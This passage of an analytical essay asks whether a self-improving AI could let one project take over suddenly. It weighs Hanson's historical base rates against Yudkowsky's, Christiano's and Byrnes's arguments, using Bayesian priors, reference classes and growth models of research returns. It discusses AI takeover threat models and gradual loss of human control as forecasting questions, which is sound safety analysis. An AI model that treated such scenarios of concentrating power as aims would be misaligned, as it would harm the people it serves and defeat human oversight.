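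It also matters why the clusters all failed. Hanson blames the need for outside insights. If that need stopped all hundred clusters, the record mainly shows how strong that obstacle is, and we would learn little from another hundred about an AI project that didn't face it.

### The starting guess

Before the first trial, Laplace's rule gives a takeover a 50 percent chance, which is far too high for almost any ambitious project. Davidson (2021) encountered this problem in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* when forecasting AGI, meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. If each year is a trial, the rule gives a 91 percent chance that researchers would have built AGI within ten years of starting in 1956. With monthly trials, the chance is 99 percent.

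Davidson therefore sets the chance of success in the first trial separately, using common sense and the record of other hard technical projects. If that chance is 1/N, a simple version of his method puts the chance of success in the next trial at 1/(N + n) after n failures. He thinks 1 in 300 is reasonable for the first year of AI research. Starting from that estimate, and counting 64 years of failure up to 2020, he gets a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 20 percent under Laplace's rule.

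One commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post that explains the method, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial" and called the approach useless. Davidson argues that the trials don't have to be real, because they are a way of spreading probability over the time or effort that success might take. He also argues that his results depend mostly on the inputs. That is reasonable, but it means we have to justify the inputs.

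We could also start by giving some probability to the event being impossible, as the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1932. Laplace's rule doesn't allow for this, because it makes a takeover practically certain if the trials go on long enough. If the probability that the event is impossible starts at one half, Haldane's formula puts the chance of a case in the next trial after n failures at 1/(n + 2)². This follows from the version in Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. After a hundred failures, the chance that at least one of fifty new projects succeeds is then 0.3 percent, about a hundredth of what Laplace's rule gives.

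The table compares these starting points, including one that the statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended in 1946. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) presents it alongside Laplace's. Jeffreys's starting point also gives an initial estimate of 50 percent, but it puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, so the estimate falls faster.

| Starting point | After 3 trials | After 100 trials | Trials needed to get below 1% |
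|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 20% | 1% | 99 |
| Jeffreys | 12.5% | 0.5% | 50 |
| Haldane, with even odds on "never" | 4% | 0.01% | 9 |
| Davidson's method, starting at 1 in 300 | 0.33% | 0.25% | 0 |

Hanson's figure of under 1 percent is therefore easy to defend, but only with assumptions that go beyond the record. Someone who starts at 1 in 300 is already below it, and a hundred failures lower that estimate by only a quarter. Someone who gives even odds to "never" falls below 1 percent after nine failures, but those even odds are an opinion about how tools and power work. Wagenmakers and colleagues quote a similar point from the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who called the probabilities given by Laplace's rule "merely minima", which other knowledge could increase.

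### What each hypothesis predicted

So far, all the trials have been of one kind. The main disagreement is about whether AI belongs with them, and comparing hypotheses helps address that question. The absence of earlier cases counts against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis gave us reason to expect some. Bayes's theorem makes this exact. We multiply the initial probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what we observed, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100 percent.

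As an invented example, suppose we assign a 5 percent probability to the hypothesis that any strong tool loop can concentrate power, with a 10 percent chance of doing so in each trial. We assign another 5 percent to the hypothesis that only automated research can do it, and the remaining 90 percent to the hypothesis that neither can. We then look at twenty strong tool loops from before automated research existed and find no takeovers.

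| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of no case in 20 trials | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strong tool loop can concentrate power | 5% | 12% | 0.6% |
| Only automated research can | 5% | 100% | 5.2% |
| Neither can | 90% | 100% | 94.1% |

The probability that automated research can concentrate power falls from 10 percent to about 5.9 percent. The record nearly rules out the general hypothesis but slightly raises the probability of the narrow one, which predicted that we would find no cases. Even a thousand more trials of the same kind could not bring the total below about 5.3 percent.

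The numbers are arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on the initial split. If we start with 9 percent on the general hypothesis and 1 percent on the narrow one, the total falls from 10 to 2.3 percent. If we reverse those, it falls only to 9.2 percent. The record also counts for little if success was unlikely in each trial even under the general hypothesis. If that chance were only 1 percent, twenty failures would again have left the total at about 9.2 percent.

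The 5.9 percent is also only the probability that automated research can concentrate power, and a particular project might still not concentrate it. If each project had a 10 percent chance of doing so under either hypothesis, the forecast for one project would be about 0.6 percent. If that chance were 50 percent under the narrow hypothesis, the forecast would be about 2.7 percent.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the fact that our species has lasted at least 200,000 years to estimate its yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. They concluded that the risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, since at that rate we would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting so long, and that it is probably below 1 in 87,000. They were careful not to extend this conclusion to dangers our ancestors did not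 face, such as nuclear war.

Anyone can protect a favourite prediction by making it narrow enough, so a narrow hypothesis invented to get round the record deserves a low starting probability. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson told readers to expect "excuses" for why the next transition was an exception, and recalled how people had said that the old rules no longer applied to the dotcom economy. But Good was writing in the 1960s about machines that design better machines, long before Hanson raised this objection, so that hypothesis was not an excuse made up afterwards. The probability it deserves depends on the reasons for thinking AI different from earlier tools.

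### Winners and witnesses

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking two questions when a study finds no harm: how many patients it followed and for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked. The first corresponds to the problem of counting chances. Hanson relied on his memory, so the second question here is what he and the historians he had read could have missed.

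Victors sometimes destroy the records of people they defeat. If the lost records belonged to groups that tried to take over and failed, we have undercounted the failures, and the surviving record is slightly better evidence for Hanson's view than it looks. It would be weaker evidence if conquerors had destroyed the records of a group that gained power by improving its own tools and later fell.

A small group could have gained sudden power over a region by improving its tools without our knowing. Nobody knew how completely the Beaker newcomers had replaced Britain's earlier population until researchers sequenced ancient DNA. If an event that large could escape notice, so could the success of one group of bronze workers. *Missing data as data* uses burglaries to illustrate the general problem. If no one reports a burglary in a survey of 99 percent of a city's residents, that is much better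 evidence that the city had none than the same result from 10 percent. For most regions and most of the last few thousand years, the historical record is more like the smaller survey.

The effect on the forecast is moderate. If we had an even chance of knowing about each past case, the upper bound from a hundred trials would rise from about 3 to about 6 percent. In the invented example, the combined probability would be 7.0 percent instead of 5.9. Secrecy could have a similar effect for modern firms, because a company that hid a strong loop might look from outside like an ordinary successful business.

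A takeover that killed everyone would leave no witnesses. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* points out that observers can only find that their own species has survived so far. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to argue that survivors therefore tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophe. Suppose half of all inhabited planets suffer a catastrophe, and only a tenth of those still have observers afterwards. Only about 9 percent of the planets that still have observers will have had a catastrophe, although the true risk was 50 percent.

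Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, quotes an extreme version of the argument, in which the Earth's survival for 4.6 billion years can't rule out that a typical neighbourhood in the cosmos is sterilised every thousand years, if observers need billions of years to evolve. Thomas denies that this survivorship effect biases our estimates of risk, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think it is unlikely to have affected theirs.

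We can judge the last few thousand years without settling that dispute. Before nuclear weapons, no group of toolmakers could have killed everyone. Conquerors usually wanted people to tax, and they often left monuments and chronicles boasting of their conquests. If a group of Bronze Age smiths had taken over the whole world and kept it, their successors would still rule it, and we would certainly know. Missing witnesses therefore barely weaken the record at the higher threshold of dominating most of the world, but lost records are a real reason for doubt at the lower threshold of a city or a kingdom.

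### Evidence that could outweigh the record

Evidence can still raise a low starting probability substantially, but it has to be strong. If we start at 1 percent, an observation that is ten times as likely in a world heading for a takeover as in one that isn't will raise the probability to about 9 percent. One that is a hundred times as likely will raise it to about 50 percent. If we start at 20 percent, as three growth transitions suggest, an observation only four times as likely will bring us to even odds.

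Winkler and colleagues took up the subject after Casey, the daughter of one of them, Smith, tested positive in a screening programme for certain genetic disorders. She was the first baby to do so, after about 13,000 negative results. Only about 1 baby in 250,000 had the disorder, but they estimated that the test would wrongly give a positive result for only about 1 healthy baby in 14,000. The result raised Casey's chance of having the disorder about 13,000-fold, to 5.3 percent. A second positive result from an equally good and independent test would have raised it above 99 percent.

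Evidence about AI rarely comes with a known error rate, so it is much harder to say how much it should change our beliefs. The blog post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that we should reason from causes instead, and asks whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth. We would answer that by working out the explosion's energy and effects, not by consulting the history of economic growth. In the comments, Hanson complained that the author had called his way of estimating rates arbitrary without offering another basis. The author replied that computer science can constrain predictions about an unprecedented future in ways that historical trends can't.

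The bomb example works because physicists had already tested the theory behind the bomb. Nobody had made a self-sustaining chain reaction before Fermi's reactor, but his team had measured neutron multiplication in a series of smaller piles and could predict closely how large a reactor had to be to sustain one. Those measurements rightly outweighed the absence of earlier cases. Computer science has no comparable theory of how quickly an AI project would gain power over the rest of the world, so for now the author's confidence seems premature. Hanson's record is not a tested theory either, and careful measurements of an actual AI project could outweigh it quite quickly.

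Both sides expect faster research and faster growth, so measuring either would do little to show whether a takeover or a general speed-up is more likely. It would be much stronger evidence for a takeover if one project kept extending its lead over its closest rivals, mostly through improvements it had made itself.

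## Whether AI belongs with earlier tools

The record of earlier toolmakers is evidence about AI only if AI resembles their tools in the ways that matter. The third step of Hanson's argument is that AI does resemble them in those ways.

### Choosing the class

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued for the outside view in a 1993 article on why managers forecast too boldly. Experiments on everyday tasks also support it. As Yudkowsky summarises them, people are far too optimistic about when they will finish their Christmas shopping, and even more so if they first picture where, when and how they will do it. They would make better estimates by remembering when they finished last year.

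That advice is easy to follow because last year's shopping is obviously the record to consult, but there is no obvious record for a self-improving AI. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Alan Hájek discussed it in a 2007 article using an old example of John Venn's. Suppose we want to know the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, will live to sixty-one. An estimate based on the records of fifty-year-old Englishmen will differ from one based on the records of people with consumption, and he belongs to both groups. Hájek argued that every major account of probability runs into some form of this problem, including accounts that don't define probability by counting cases.

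Hans Reichenbach usually recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This might work for John Smith, since doctors have seen many consumptives of his age. For self-improving AI, the narrowest class had hardly any members in 2008 besides Lenat's Eurisko, so forecasters have to use wider classes, and they have chosen very different ones.

| Class | Who put AI in it | What it suggests |
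|---|---|---|
| Growth transitions, such as farming and industry | Hanson | Very fast growth, with moderate gains for first movers |
| Computer hardware | The inventor Ray Kurzweil | Steady exponential progress |
| Beliefs in the coming of a new world | A blog commenter | Nothing much happens |
| The first replicator and the human brain | Yudkowsky | One lineage takes nearly everything |

Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) calls arguments over such lists "reference class tennis". The commenter in the third row gave his class a success rate of zero and dismissed the intelligence explosion on that basis. Yudkowsky thinks that when each person finds a different class obvious, they are probably all extrapolating too far.

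He proposes removing the labels and asking how much the events themselves tell us about AI. Without the label "growth transition", the farming case is that some people in the Near East began to plant cereals and their descendants slowly spread. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* concludes that an inference from this to self-improving AI sounds pretty weak. It does, but an inference to AI from a molecule that began to copy itself in a tidal pool also sounds weak.

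A better test is Yudkowsky's suggestion that the outside view should work less well on a new case that differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another. Hanson's class does better on this test than one might expect, because its members are so varied. AI is arguably no further from the steam engine than the steam engine is from the first animal brains. But this defence works only if Hanson keeps animal brains and early humans in the class, and in those cases the first movers took nearly everything. If he keeps only farming, industry and ordinary tools, AI differs from them more than they differ from one another, because none of them changed the brains that did the inventing.

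Hanson would count this among the excuses he had warned about, but we can still judge each excuse on its merits. Dotcom enthusiasts never explained why a company without profits had become worth more than before. Yudkowsky did name a cause that he thought would change, so we can ask whether it will change and whether that matters.

### The weak inside view

In 2008 Yudkowsky accepted that detailed forecasts based on a process's inner workings usually go wrong. He recommended what he called the weak inside view, which means identifying what has been causing a trend, looking for large changes in that cause, and predicting only the direction of the effect, without dates or growth rates.

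The cause he had in mind was the human brain. Yudkowsky later said that brains of essentially one design produced all the technology in known history. He allows that people may have kept evolving over the past ten thousand years, but only slightly compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee. When a reader objected that brains rewire themselves all the time, Yudkowsky answered that he meant the methods by which brains learn, which stay the same while the connections change. Farming, printing and science gave people more knowledge and more colleagues but did not change those methods, whereas an AI system that designed a better AI system would be changing how the system learns.

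He supports this with an argument from economics called the Lucas critique. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relation known as the Phillips curve. Governments seemed able to reduce one by accepting more of the other. But the relation came from a time when the Federal Reserve was trying to hold inflation down. When it stopped trying, employers and workers began to expect inflation and plan for it, so the curve shifted, and in the 1970s the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that economists should model whatever would stay fixed when the policy changed, such as people's preferences and the available technology, which economists call microfoundations.

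Yudkowsky applies the idea to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. He once asked Kurzweil about a chart of Kurzweil's that showed the same trend continuing after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because engineers produce the trend and faster engineers should therefore speed it up.

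Suppose that researchers of constant speed double the speed of computers every 18 months, and that the researchers then move onto the computers themselves. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, then 4.5, and so on. The total is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months,

after which the speed would be infinite. This is the growth equation with a returns exponent of 2. Yudkowsky doesn't believe the figure, since physical limits would intervene, but he does believe the direction. For an extreme case, he imagines minds that think a million times as fast as ours. They would live through the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours, and it would be odd to expect them to need another 18 months for their next computer.

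This is a strong argument against Kurzweil's chart. It is weaker against Hanson, who also expects the old trend to break and predicts growth at least 60 times as fast as today's. He does assume that the past pattern in who gains will continue. The Lucas critique applies to that assumption too, but the pattern depends on leakage and the in-house share, and faster thinking doesn't obviously change either in favour of one group. If every company's researchers sped up together, the speed-up would be general rather than confined to one group.

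Nobody knows how reliable the weak inside view is. Yudkowsky's critics asked whether it did any better than chance, and one wanted a list of past questions with the answers each method gave at the time. Yudkowsky mentioned Ted Nelson and Eric Drexler, who foresaw much about the internet, and the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw nuclear weapons. He thought they had done better than people who said such things had never happened and so never would. But we remember these three because they turned out to be right. Another commenter admitted that the outside view often fails but said the inside view fails much more often.

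### What counts as recursive

Hanson denied that a change in the brain would be so special. Many important innovations, he wrote, have let people deliberately control something they previously had to take as given, and each made further improvements easier. Writing, science and computers all improved people's ability to make improvements. He asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to mental architecture. One can describe almost anything as completely new or as one more example of something familiar, so he thought the dispute was about which abstractions are most useful.

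Yudkowsky answered that an abstraction is no use if it is too coarse to show the feedback loop in question. His example was an imaginary computer mouse that raised its user's IQ by one point with every click. Engelbart's real mouse made it a little easier to edit text, while the imaginary one would also have made him better at everything else, including inventing the next mouse.

The two kinds of tool differ in degree, though the difference may be enormous. Yudkowsky considered what would happen if people used genetic engineering to raise the average IQ of the next generation to 140. He thought the effect on society would be almost inconceivable, but he didn't count it as an intelligence explosion, partly because each round of improvement would take about 18 years. So even a direct change to the brain doesn't meet his standard if each round is slow. Whether a process is recursive therefore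 matters less than quantities we could in principle measure, such as how long each round takes and how much of the work of invention it improves.

Hanson also wanted any new abstraction tested on familiar events before anyone applied it to the distant future. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. This is good advice, but it is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky than it seems, because growth economists have long assumed that more research effort produces more progress and have tested that assumption on many industries. No one has tested how much a better-designed mind would add.

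Yudkowsky informally ranks three ways to use a given amount of computing power. He expects running more minds to achieve the least, running larger or faster minds to achieve more, and running better-designed minds to achieve the most. His evidence is that no number of chimpanzees can do one person's intellectual work. Hanson's forecasts came from a model of brain emulations, in which the main gain comes from copying workers quickly. After reading a draft of Yudkowsky's paper, Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean the modeler thinks it is negligible.

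Hanson also reads the chimpanzee comparison differently. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, he argues against a local explosion partly on the grounds that human and primate brains seem to differ only modestly, and that humans won mainly by sharing culture. Sharing culture plausibly has a threshold above which knowledge accumulates instead of being lost when the animal that learned it dies, so a small difference in brains could have led to a huge difference in results. If that is right, AI systems that learn from human writing have already crossed the threshold, and we shouldn't expect a second jump of the same kind. The archaeological record doesn't show which reading is right, because a species needs a suitable brain before it can accumulate culture at all.

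Hanson gave the growth series a quarter to a half chance of not continuing, yet he put the chance of a sudden takeover at under 1 percent. These estimates are consistent only if he thought a takeover unlikely even if the series failed. If the series has a 25 percent chance of failing, the chance of a takeover in that case must be below 4 percent, and if it has a 50 percent chance, below 2 percent. His low estimate must therefore also depend on his views about leakage and small insights, not on the growth series alone.

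### A change spread across the economy

Paul Christiano, whose definition of a slow takeoff appears earlier, accepts that machines will improve machines, but he doesn't expect this to come before they surpass people at other work. In a 2022 exchange with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he argued that improving AI is one of many jobs that people do. If AI gets better at jobs in general, it should overtake people at AI research at roughly the same time as at other work. In a range he made up, AI would be superhuman at 15 to 60 percent of tasks before it was superhuman at AI research.

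Research is also a mixture of tasks. As AI takes over some of them, people will go on adding value in the rest, so Christiano expects progress to speed up over years, without a single moment when self-improvement suddenly takes off. He predicted that when AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and probably about a trillion. He also expected large laboratories, with computing budgets of at least hundreds of millions of dollars, to build the most powerful systems. This last prediction has held up well so far.

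J. Storrs Hall, who writes about future technology, compared AI with aviation in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. Aviation, he said, attracted almost no money until the Wright brothers' demonstrations in France and a great deal afterwards. Better results bring in money and talent, which bring better results. This is a feedback loop, but it runs through a whole industry, and every serious competitor benefits from it.

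Soares replied that his own expectations don't depend much on self-improvement. Natural selection pushed humans past some threshold that chimpanzees had not reached, and then a process that was neither evolution nor brain redesign produced most of our achievements. He expects more shocks like that. He also guessed that he and Yudkowsky had earlier confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds, which is a significant concession because the old debate was about self-improvement. Another participant added that humans did not have to evolve separate abilities for astrophysics, economics and biotechnology, because one brain design was enough for all of them, so an AI system that could do one science might soon do them all.

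That may well be true, and it would weaken Christiano's expectation that skills will arrive one by one. But modern science took many countries centuries to develop, so it is weak evidence that one project would succeed alone. Christiano himself once gave about a 30 percent chance to a takeoff too fast to meet his definition of a slow one, and 10 to 20 percent to something more like the world Yudkowsky imagines. These odds are far above Hanson's, though people often count Christiano on Hanson's side.

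### Doubts about the growth itself

Even if AI differs from earlier tools, its growth may resemble theirs. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is willing to suppose that AI may approach human intelligence, but the claim also requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time. He thinks a claim this extraordinary needs much better evidence than anyone has given.

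Thorstad's main worry is that good ideas become harder to find. For each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, and the industry made up for it by spending vastly more on research. Thorstad thinks the difficulty comes from the problems being studied, and that replacing human researchers with artificial ones won't remove it.

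If ideas got harder to find at the rate the chip figures imply, Yudkowsky's loop would slow slightly but not stop. At one doubling every two years, an eighteenfold rise in research effort over 43 years means that each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. In Yudkowsky's example, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast. With the extra research, the second doubling would take about 10 months instead of 9, and the whole series would take 42 months instead of 36.

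Thorstad's other objections weaken the example more. He notes that one slow component can hold back a whole process, and that building factories, mining materials and generating power will not become thousands of times faster overnight. Transistors are also approaching the size of atoms. Faster computers don't make proportionally better researchers, either. Transistor counts rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves.

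Whether progress in chess looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. If two players start out equal and one gains 400 points twice, the odds rise to ten to one and then to a hundred to one, so steady growth in Elo points is exponential growth in odds. Better software has also raised ratings. Yudkowsky compares IBM's Deep Blue, rated about 2,700, with a later program that reached 3,202 on about a fifth of the computing power. But he also notes that chess programs improved especially fast once programmers began to publish their code, which is the kind of shared progress Hanson's account would lead us to expect.

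Thorstad then finds little positive evidence in the two best-known philosophical defences of an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers had argued that a more intelligent designer makes a proportionally more intelligent machine, and supported this by comparing what Turing designed with what an average person could have designed. That is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Nick Bostrom assumed that an AI system gets easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent, and cited Moore's law as progress made with roughly constant effort, but that effort rose eighteenfold.

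These criticisms seem right, but they concern a much larger claim than the claim that a local takeover is possible. The conquistadors did not need to be a thousand times as capable as the Aztecs. Thorstad allows that research may carry AI "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge without much trouble, and a jump that only one project made might be enough for a takeover. He has also softened his wording, calling the growth assumptions implausible in the 2022 paper but undersupported in the later version for *Philosophical Studies*.

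### Hanson's update

By 2022, large AI models had begun to impress people, and some readers were urging Hanson to change his mind. He replied in *Foom Update* that the new systems offer little support for the idea of a sudden takeover. They did "basically zero" self-improvement, and the best were not much better than the second and third best. He also thought that their values were simple and separate from the rest of the system, so improving one part need not change the system's goals. He treated all of this as weak evidence about fully advanced AI, which he thought was a long way off. In 2023 he still described the takeover scenario as a chain of assumptions that were unlikely to all be true.

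His point about competitors has held up best, since several companies still have models of broadly similar ability. His point about self-improvement is out of date, because AI companies now use their models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, although people still choose the goals. One reader of *Foom Update* had already objected that Hanson was looking for the wrong thing. The reader argued that better AI tools were making it easier for people to try new designs, and called this loop human-assisted foom. His point about values is also doubtful for today's language models, which learn what they know and how they behave in the same network.

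Hanson saw little evidence about whether brain emulations or AI would come first. That was generous to his own forecast, because AI has advanced a great deal since then and nobody is close to emulating a human brain. But Yudkowsky expected a small group to develop powerful AI, and a large industry has developed it instead. Christiano's view has been more accurate than either of theirs on both points.

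### A new kind of algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's algorithms bear on AI safety, thinks all this evidence comes from the wrong kind of AI. In 2025 he defended something close to the original scenario, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability before the world notices. He expects this to happen when someone discovers a different and fairly simple learning algorithm that works more like the human cortex, and he doesn't expect large language models to get there however much companies improve them.

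Byrnes argues that such an algorithm must exist because we use one. The cortex consists of something like a hundred million similar units, and the instructions for building it have to fit in a rather small genome. People with the same brain design as hunters on the savannah later invented farming, computers and rockets. Nobody yet knows how the algorithm works, but a team that found out could perhaps train a system at human level on something like a single gaming computer. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take up to 30 person-years of research, completed within two years. He compares the process to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from scratch. Getting such a program to the level of a strong human player was hard, but getting it well beyond that took little further work.

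This scenario doesn't depend on a loop of self-improvement. Byrnes thinks that by the time a system is good enough at AI research to redesign itself, the critical step is already over. Hanson's record of tools improving tools is therefore largely irrelevant to the scenario, which depends instead on small teams being able to make sudden and enormous technical breakthroughs. Byrnes concedes that the record of such breakthroughs isn't encouraging, because people rarely overlook a feasible breakthrough for years when it could be extremely profitable. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

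Hanson had described this idea in 2016, in a passage Muehlhauser reproduces, as a belief that one team could find a powerful set of design innovations first and keep them secret, and he compared it to "a super-villain comic book plot". His more serious objections were that a system's overall design had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research, and that brains resemble cities and economies, where many useful details matter more than the plan. Byrnes's critics made similar points in 2025. One noted that several rival designs match the standard one for language models without clearly beating it, which suggests that progress comes mostly from scale. Another calculated that the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections would need about 100 terabytes of memory, thousands of times what a gaming computer's graphics card holds.

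Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave about a 3 percent chance to an extreme version in which a small team with less computing power than 32 advanced AI chips goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-funded group has built powerful AI. He gave about 10 percent to a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research. He also thought the huge investment in AI was about twice as likely under a gradual view as under Byrnes's sudden one. By Bayes's theorem, someone who was 50 percent confident in the sudden view should then drop to 33 percent, while someone who was 90 percent confident should drop only to 82. The two men can therefore accept the same evidence and still disagree widely, because they started with very different confidence in the sudden view.

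### Danger without a sudden takeover

Some people who fear AI now say their case doesn't depend on any of this. One defender of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said the book had shown him that a sudden takeover is not essential to the argument. On this view, it is enough that people eventually build a system that could take over if its goals are wrong. However slowly they get there, they can't practise on such a system beforehand.

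A critic answered that without a sudden takeover there may be no such system. AI could gain influence gradually, through many releases by many companies, and people could correct the faults of each release in the next, as they have done with chatbots. A reader of the exchange doubted that this was reassuring, because in a gradual transition people may not be able to tell when they have lost control, and the transition gets harder to stop as more of the economy depends on AI.

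The critic is right that speed affects how much people can learn from their mistakes, so Hanson's question still matters for safety. But even if Hanson's historical argument is entirely correct, it makes only one route to disaster unlikely.

### What would settle it

If AI belongs with earlier tools, it should affect research much as better lathes affected engineering. A laboratory that adopts it will speed up, but its people will still limit the pace, so with the same staff and computing power the gains should shrink from one generation of models to the next. If AI has taken over the role of human brains in research, progress should keep accelerating even with staff and computing power fixed, for enough generations to rule out a temporary burst. That would show that the old relation between researchers and progress no longer held, which is the kind of break the Lucas critique is about.

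No company holds its computing power fixed for long, so an outside observer would have to estimate how much of the progress came from more chips and how much from better ideas. The observer would also need to know where the ideas came from. If the laboratory kept accelerating after it stopped using new methods from outside, that would be evidence against Hanson's explanation of why toolmakers need a community, and a good reason to take AI out of his class. If the laboratory slowed down whenever its rivals stopped publishing or its customers stopped reporting problems, Hanson would have been right to include AI.

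None of this would test Byrnes's view, because he expects the decisive system to come from a different line of research. The warning sign would be a small group matching the largest models at a wide range of tasks with a tiny fraction of their computing power. He estimates that this might happen less than two years before superintelligence, and possibly only days before.

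## How strong a loop must be to run away, and how strong the present one is

With a fixed supply of people and computers, AI research would keep accelerating only if each improvement made the next one arrive sooner. The growth equation introduced earlier, dA/dt = kA^r, in which A is capability and r the returns exponent, makes this condition exact. (Its constant k has nothing to do with the carry-over factor in Engelbart's loop.)

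A small gain takes a time equal to its size, dA, divided by the speed of progress, kA^r. Adding up these times from A to 2A gives the length of one doubling:

A^(1−r) · (2^(1−r) − 1) / (k(1 − r)).

The next doubling starts from 2A, which multiplies this by 2^(1−r). Every doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. (At r = 1 the formula divides zero by zero, but the doublings then all take the same time.)

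At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only 7.7 times as long as the first. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the one before, so A keeps growing but at a falling percentage rate.

| Returns exponent r | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year | Infinitely many doublings |
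|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 115% | 20.2 years | Never |
| 1.0 | 100% | 10 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 87% | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 1.4 | 76% | 3.9 years | 4.1 years |
| 2.0 | 50% | 2.0 years | 2 years |

Small differences in r eventually have very large effects but are hard to detect early. Three doublings take about 3.5 years at r = 0.8 and 2.6 years at r = 1.2, and measurements of AI progress are noisy enough to hide a gap of that size.

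The date at which A would become infinite is a vertical asymptote. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach it. Some limit would stop the growth first, but the equation could still describe much of it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), also expect such growth to flatten into an S-shaped curve, but add that nobody knows at what point.

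### Where the exponent comes from

Most recent estimates build on a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In his model, progress depends on the number of researchers, L, and on what they have already discovered:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β).

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ measures crowding. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 41 percent, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.5, the growth rate the same researchers can achieve falls by 29 percent each time A doubles.

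With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. Better tools don't create more researchers, so progress slows unless somebody keeps hiring. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that this exponent is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

AI that could do all of a researcher's work would change the equation. Let A now stand for efficiency, meaning how much research AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power available. The research workforce is then L = C · A, so doubling A doubles the workforce. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

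dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β),

and the returns exponent is r = 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, which means that the extra researchers help more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas hurts.

Many authors publish the ratio λ/β instead and, confusingly, also call it r. The threshold is the same, because λ/β is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. But the ratio alone doesn't determine how fast growth would accelerate. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5, the exponent is 1.2, and each doubling is 13 percent shorter than the last. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the ratio is still 1.5, but the exponent is only 1.1 and each doubling is 7 percent shorter.

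Ord points out that this models an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and not strictly of intelligence, because it produces ever more copies of a researcher who never gets any cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter whenever that was more productive.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β from historical growth rates. If efficiency, A, grows at a constant rate while research effort keeps growing, the extra effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, the ratio is 1.5.

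Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the ratio for three subfields of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for the research institute Epoch AI. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. But the 90 percent intervals are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last excludes a loop that fades out. They measured research effort by the number of people who had published in each subfield, which misses useful work in neighbouring subfields. They warn that the data behind the debate are shakier than most people realise.

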